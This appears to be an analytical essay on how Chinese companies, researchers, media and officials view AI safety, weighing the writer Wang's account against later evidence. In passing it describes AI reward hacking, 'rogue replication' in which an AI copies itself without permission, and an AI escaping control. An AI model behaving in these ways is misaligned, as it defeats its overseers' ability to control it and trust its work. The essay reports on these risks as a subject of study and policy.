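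H offered a more material explanation for why Chinese companies cooperate badly. He said people have only recently stopped worrying about subsistence, and their attitude is still "let me eat first". Wang replied that American-style consensus takes time, openness and a fairly wealthy society. They were discussing industry, and neither mentioned altruism. H's remark would apply at least as well to a movement that asks people to put distant strangers or future generations first, though this extends his point.

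Open-source software suggests how an imported movement can succeed under these conditions. H said that even graduates of China's best universities have to learn its principles, which American engineers take for granted. Yet it spread, for what Du Lei described as largely practical reasons. Publishing models made researchers influential, he said, and local governments subsidized the work heavily after DeepSeek's success. Hua Han, the other investor, added that it helped companies gain a reputation and users. Effective altruism offered Chinese companies and city governments no comparable reward. AI safety could offer one if officials or customers began to demand it.

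Some of her material suggests that caution comes from the government. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets AI models operate a computer, became far more popular in China than in the United States. By the time Wang talked to the two investors that March, the Chinese government had begun calling for less excitement. She mentions this only in passing, but it fits her description two months later of companies and users rushing ahead while the state decides when to slow them.

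### Western safety researchers and the race

Wang argues most directly with safety researchers in London. She told Du Lei and Hua Han that some of them worry that countries such as Britain, Australia, Indonesia and Singapore are building national AI systems on open Chinese models, and that China could one day use this dependence as a weapon. She answers that they are partly right, since local governments subsidise open models heavily, but that the companies want profits and will stop publishing models once doing so is no longer profitable.

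This is a sensible reply to anyone who sees a single grand plan in Beijing, but it is less reassuring about dependence on Chinese models. A country that had built its public services on one could keep using the version it had, but would lose updates if the company stopped releasing them, whether for profit or on orders. Hua Han pointed out that several Chinese companies already keep their best models closed and have never promised to keep publishing models indefinitely.

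Wang also challenges the belief that China is racing America to build AGI. This belief matters for safety because people who oppose slowing down often argue that China wouldn't slow down. In *Mandate of AI* she writes that Chinese AI people "simply don't think about the race at all". Almost nobody in the laboratories believed they were nearly equal to Silicon Valley. Every researcher the visitors met was devoted to Claude, which they used through unofficial resellers, and most of the companies proudly showed screenshots of praise from people such as Elon Musk.

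Her wording is stronger than her evidence supports. Almost every laboratory had made coding a top priority, partly because the contest between ChatGPT and Claude had defined the frontier, so they were watching the leaders. But nearly every team also admitted to being scared of a domestic rival, Doubao, whose maker, ByteDance, could put it in front of more users than any of them could reach. A company may therefore feel unable to slow down even if it has no wish to beat America.

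A month after the essay, Wang was one of six contributors to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), published on 12 June. The others included Emmie Hine, who studies Chinese AI governance at the Safe AI Forum. The editors asked what good ideas were emerging outside the nationalistic debates, and whether either country was giving citizens the tools to shape how AI develops. The second question raises a subject missing from *Mandate of AI*, in which companies build the technology, the state decides its purpose, and the public has no part in either.

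## How Western readers received her accounts, and what other evidence shows

Western readers who respond to Wang by name are hard to find, and most are hosts and editors who already liked her work. They have engaged much more with her writing on Chinese technology culture than with her remarks on AI risk. The wider debate about China and AI safety in 2026 covers many of the same topics, but its participants were not replying to her.

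### Readers who name her

Kuo gave the fullest response, on the Sinica Podcast in January 2026. He admired how easily Wang moves between Chinese and American ways of thinking, and asked whether her judgments change depending on where she stands. He suggested she might hold one view of the Industrial Party as a Chinese person in China and another when explaining it to Americans. "I think I do," Wang answered. She said she has had a "double consciousness" since childhood and accepts that two accounts can look contradictory and both be true. But she said her taste stays the same in both languages. She still thinks a Zhang Yimou film from the 1990s is good, even though she thinks he later became a propagandist.

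That reply is more convincing for films than for politics. Kuo's question is harder to answer on a subject like state control of AI, and Wang did not discuss it in that context. But she frankly told him that she is not a technologist and is "really sensitive to vibes", which is a fair description of essays that rely on conversations and observed moods.

ChinaTalk has mostly let Wang present her views without challenge, though its host doubted Alibaba's conviction. In ChinaTalk's *We Are All Wall Dancers Now*, she interviews the writer Yi-Ling Liu about the Chinese internet. Her one clear disagreement with a specialist came when she responded to Nathan Lambert's view of Chinese researchers' temperament.

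### The faith gap a year later

Wang's "faith gap" has narrowed since she described it in September 2025. A year later the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists and found that the old certainty that China wasn't interested in AGI was weakening. One reason was a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek was devoted to building AGI. Liang was the only believer the engineer H had been able to name.

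Other companies have since moved the same way. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong user jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match human abilities but not far exceed them. This may be the most defensible remaining version of the faith gap. It would also explain a lack of fear, since AI about as capable as a colleague sounds easier to supervise than AI far more capable than anyone.

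Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to help a huge number of industries, whereas Americans ask whether every new result means AGI is close. This supports Wang's account, but she had already cited Sheehan in 2025, so his agreement adds little evidence.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, offered Thompson a different reason for the companies' silence about risk. He thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to use the Americans' work on the hard problems of alignment and security. If he is right, that could explain why researchers said so little without the engineering temperament Lambert describes or the unwritten contract with the state Wang describes.

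A post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, is the best evidence of what at least one Chinese AI researcher thinks when he isn't talking to foreign visitors. Irene Zhang (2026) translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* after it went viral in September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. The researchers Wang met cheerfully told her they wanted AI to replace them, but Liu mourns the prospect. He keeps working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, and he wrote that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

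This is hard to reconcile with Wang's claim that Chinese researchers ignore the race, although Liu means a race between companies more than between countries. He supports her on another point when he breaks off his description of a happy, communist future because he is worried about the censors. Wang had to infer such caution from polite answers in conference rooms. His main fear is that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially distrusts Anthropic. He doesn't describe AI escaping everyone's control.

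### What reaches Chinese readers

Calvin Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) analyses how 61 mainland Chinese media sources handled four Western essays warning that superintelligence will arrive within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | America should keep its lead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
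| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | America and China may race to superintelligence | over 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, which people can defend against | over 20 |

Duff estimates that coverage of the last two probably reached more than a million readers, and coverage of the others hundreds of thousands. Zhihu discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. Amodei runs Anthropic and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, yet a popular WeChat account called him "gentle and elegant".

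Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position. He also calls the coverage sympathetic, which that count can't establish. A neutral summary shows that an argument reached people, but not whether they believed it or just enjoyed a frightening story. His sample also includes only sources that chose to cover the essays. Even so, it rules out the idea that educated Chinese readers have never encountered the case for existential risk.

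Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between America and China, though it was a central theme of all four essays. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published Amodei's essay almost in full but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual editors made these choices without instructions from the state.

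The editors cut what Amodei said about the Party but kept what he said about the dangers of AI. This complicates Wang's explanation for the silence she met on her tour, because the dangers do not seem to be a forbidden subject. Her explanation could still be right, since an editor takes less risk in summarising an American's fears than a DeepSeek employee does in describing his own to foreigners. But the restriction would have to be on who may talk about the future, and to whom, rather than on the topic itself.

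Duff has some ties to Wang's circle. He did the work on a fellowship at GovAI, where Wang was a winter fellow. He thanks GovAI's 2026 winter fellows for comments, along with Emmie Hine, who contributed to the same ChinaFile conversation as Wang, and Zilan Qian, who read a draft of *Mandate of AI*. His counts are still a different kind of evidence from her impressions, and someone else could repeat them.

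State-affiliated outlets played a small part in Duff's sample, but by September 2026 they were carrying the warnings too. In *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, David Cowhig (2026) translated a *Global Times* story, republished by Guangming Online, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

The Chinese press has also covered effective altruism. In November TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* (2026) explained at length the philosophy behind AI safety and its influence on Silicon Valley. The headline uses *youxiao lita zhuyi*, the translation Benjamin Todd had hoped to avoid eight years earlier. It also presents EA as an influence on California, which fits the small size of the Chinese groups.

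Surveys suggest that the Chinese public is less worried about AI than the American public. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45 per cent of Americans. The essay cautions against reading this as simple enthusiasm of the kind Wang described at the 2026 Spring Festival. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost jobs in the state sector, and the official message was that history could not be stopped. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the present opportunity will be left out for good. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who fears being left out may well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial. However, this fear is about work and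 is not evidence that people worry about human survival.

### Safety work outside the conference rooms

Chinese institutions concerned with severe AI risks are more substantial than a reader of *Mandate of AI* would guess. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain and other governments. The three researchers call its emergence a pivotal moment for governing the most advanced AI in China, but they expect it to face serious challenges at home and growing tension abroad. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) still saw obstacles to turning the experts' ambition into influence.

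CnAISDA fits half of Wang's social contract. The people who took up the large questions were indeed established experts, and not company engineers or a student movement. But they seem to have taken more initiative than her picture of a state handing out responsibilities would suggest. (Guest also supervised Duff's study and Elmgren commented on it, so the outside evidence on Chinese AI safety comes from rather few people.)

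Concordia AI does more technical work that Wang's essays omit. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse, lists a framework for managing severe risks that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, and a technical report that evaluates more than 20 models across seven kinds of risk. Concordia has also tested whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous requests about biology. In 2023, Lao Mein could find only field-building at Concordia.

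In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's efforts to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. So companies that Wang wrote about are doing some safety work. They may not be doing it out of fear of human extinction, because reward hacking also makes a model a bad product.

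*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. That inference is a little hasty, because *anquan*, the word translated here as "security", is broad enough that such an incident could be a large data leak. The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC 260, a Chinese standards committee, is stronger evidence because it explicitly names the risks of AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction and of "rogue replication", in which an AI copies itself without permission.

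Lambert observed that Chinese researchers have less developed views on AI's long-term effects, and comments by senior scientists give this some support. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews years of comments by Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. All three recognise dangers and want people to address them, but the review finds some of their views fuzzy, as if nobody had argued hard with them in the way people would on, for example, LessWrong.

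Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, offers a reason for that after his own visit. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he stresses that China lacks independent nonprofits where a few odd people could win over one rich patron and pursue an unpopular idea for a decade. He thinks almost the whole Western safety field came from such nonprofits. His explanation closely matches Wang's remark about Silicon Valley's civil society, but is more specific about what China lacks.

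### What Beijing said in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, several American AI leaders called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Amodei proposed a coordinated approach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Channing Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China (Catherine Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026).

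In the same weeks, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen's essay never mentions extinction. Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, and then about cyberattacks.

Chen's essay is good evidence for the view that Chinese officials worry little about existential risk, because he was free to choose which fears to list. The "fearmongering" remark is weaker evidence because the proposal came from a man who wants to keep advanced chips from China, so Beijing had reason to reject it whatever officials thought of the risk. Similarly, Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that month, but his remark doesn't show that Americans are unworried about AI.

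Chinese confidence in the state may also matter. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), the reporter Lily Kuo writes that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. She imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. One would expect this attitude from Wang's idea of AI as an instrument. Such a response assumes that somebody notices in time and that the system has not spread. TC 260's concern about rogue replication suggests that some Chinese experts have recognised the weakness in these assumptions.

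Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about incidents. Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Neither side agreed to slow down, and Lee quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Agreeing to talk commits Beijing to little, so the dialogue shows little more than that Beijing considers the subject worth discussing.

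On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article shows that the idea is present in the Party and is not too Western for it to print.

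How much weight the article carries is less clear. Some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Three days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and afterwards said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

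### Whether the Western arguments carry over

On LessWrong, the dispute that Lao Mein began in 2023 has become more practical. Volunteers now translate safety and rationalist writing into Chinese through projects such as Babel Translation, partly because they hope for an international pause in AI development. In an earlier post, jacquesthibs had argued that the Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China.

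alkjash (2026), in *On Social Reality in China*, welcomes the translators' work but expects cultural roadblocks. People in China, on this account, live with social media that Westerners would find repellent, and enforce virtue through shame and "face". They are more cynical about human nature and respect strength more than kindness. Their nationalism comes from collective insecurity after a century of humiliation. An appeal to save humanity, made by foreigners who ask China to stop building something, would run into several of these at once.

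The post's author, who left China at four, calls it "intuitions and anecdotes" and draws on older immigrants, television dramas and online novels. The cynicism could also have the opposite effect, since someone who expects powerful people to lie may readily believe that an AI company is hiding a danger. The point about insecurity has better support, because the state media's "Cold War playbook" response in September fits it well.

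Duff gives the translators their best argument, which is that Chinese outlets summarised the four essays promptly and seriously without anyone in the West asking them to. He adds that Chinese academics and journalists digest foreign debates and feed them into the drafting of regulation, a process Sheehan has studied. The *Qiushi* article fits this too, since "intelligence explosion" is a term from the Western debate. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Western descriptions of the danger have spread in China, but the proposal to slow down has so far only been rejected.

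Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, thinks that could change if Chinese policymakers came to see AI safety as their own priority rather than a foreign demand. He says this happened with climate change, with a turning point in the late 2000s. He argues that energy security can't be the whole explanation, because China is also moving away from coal, which it has plenty of. But climate policy also gave China solar panels and electric cars to sell to the world, while slowing AI would hold back an industry that the government is trying to spread through the whole economy.
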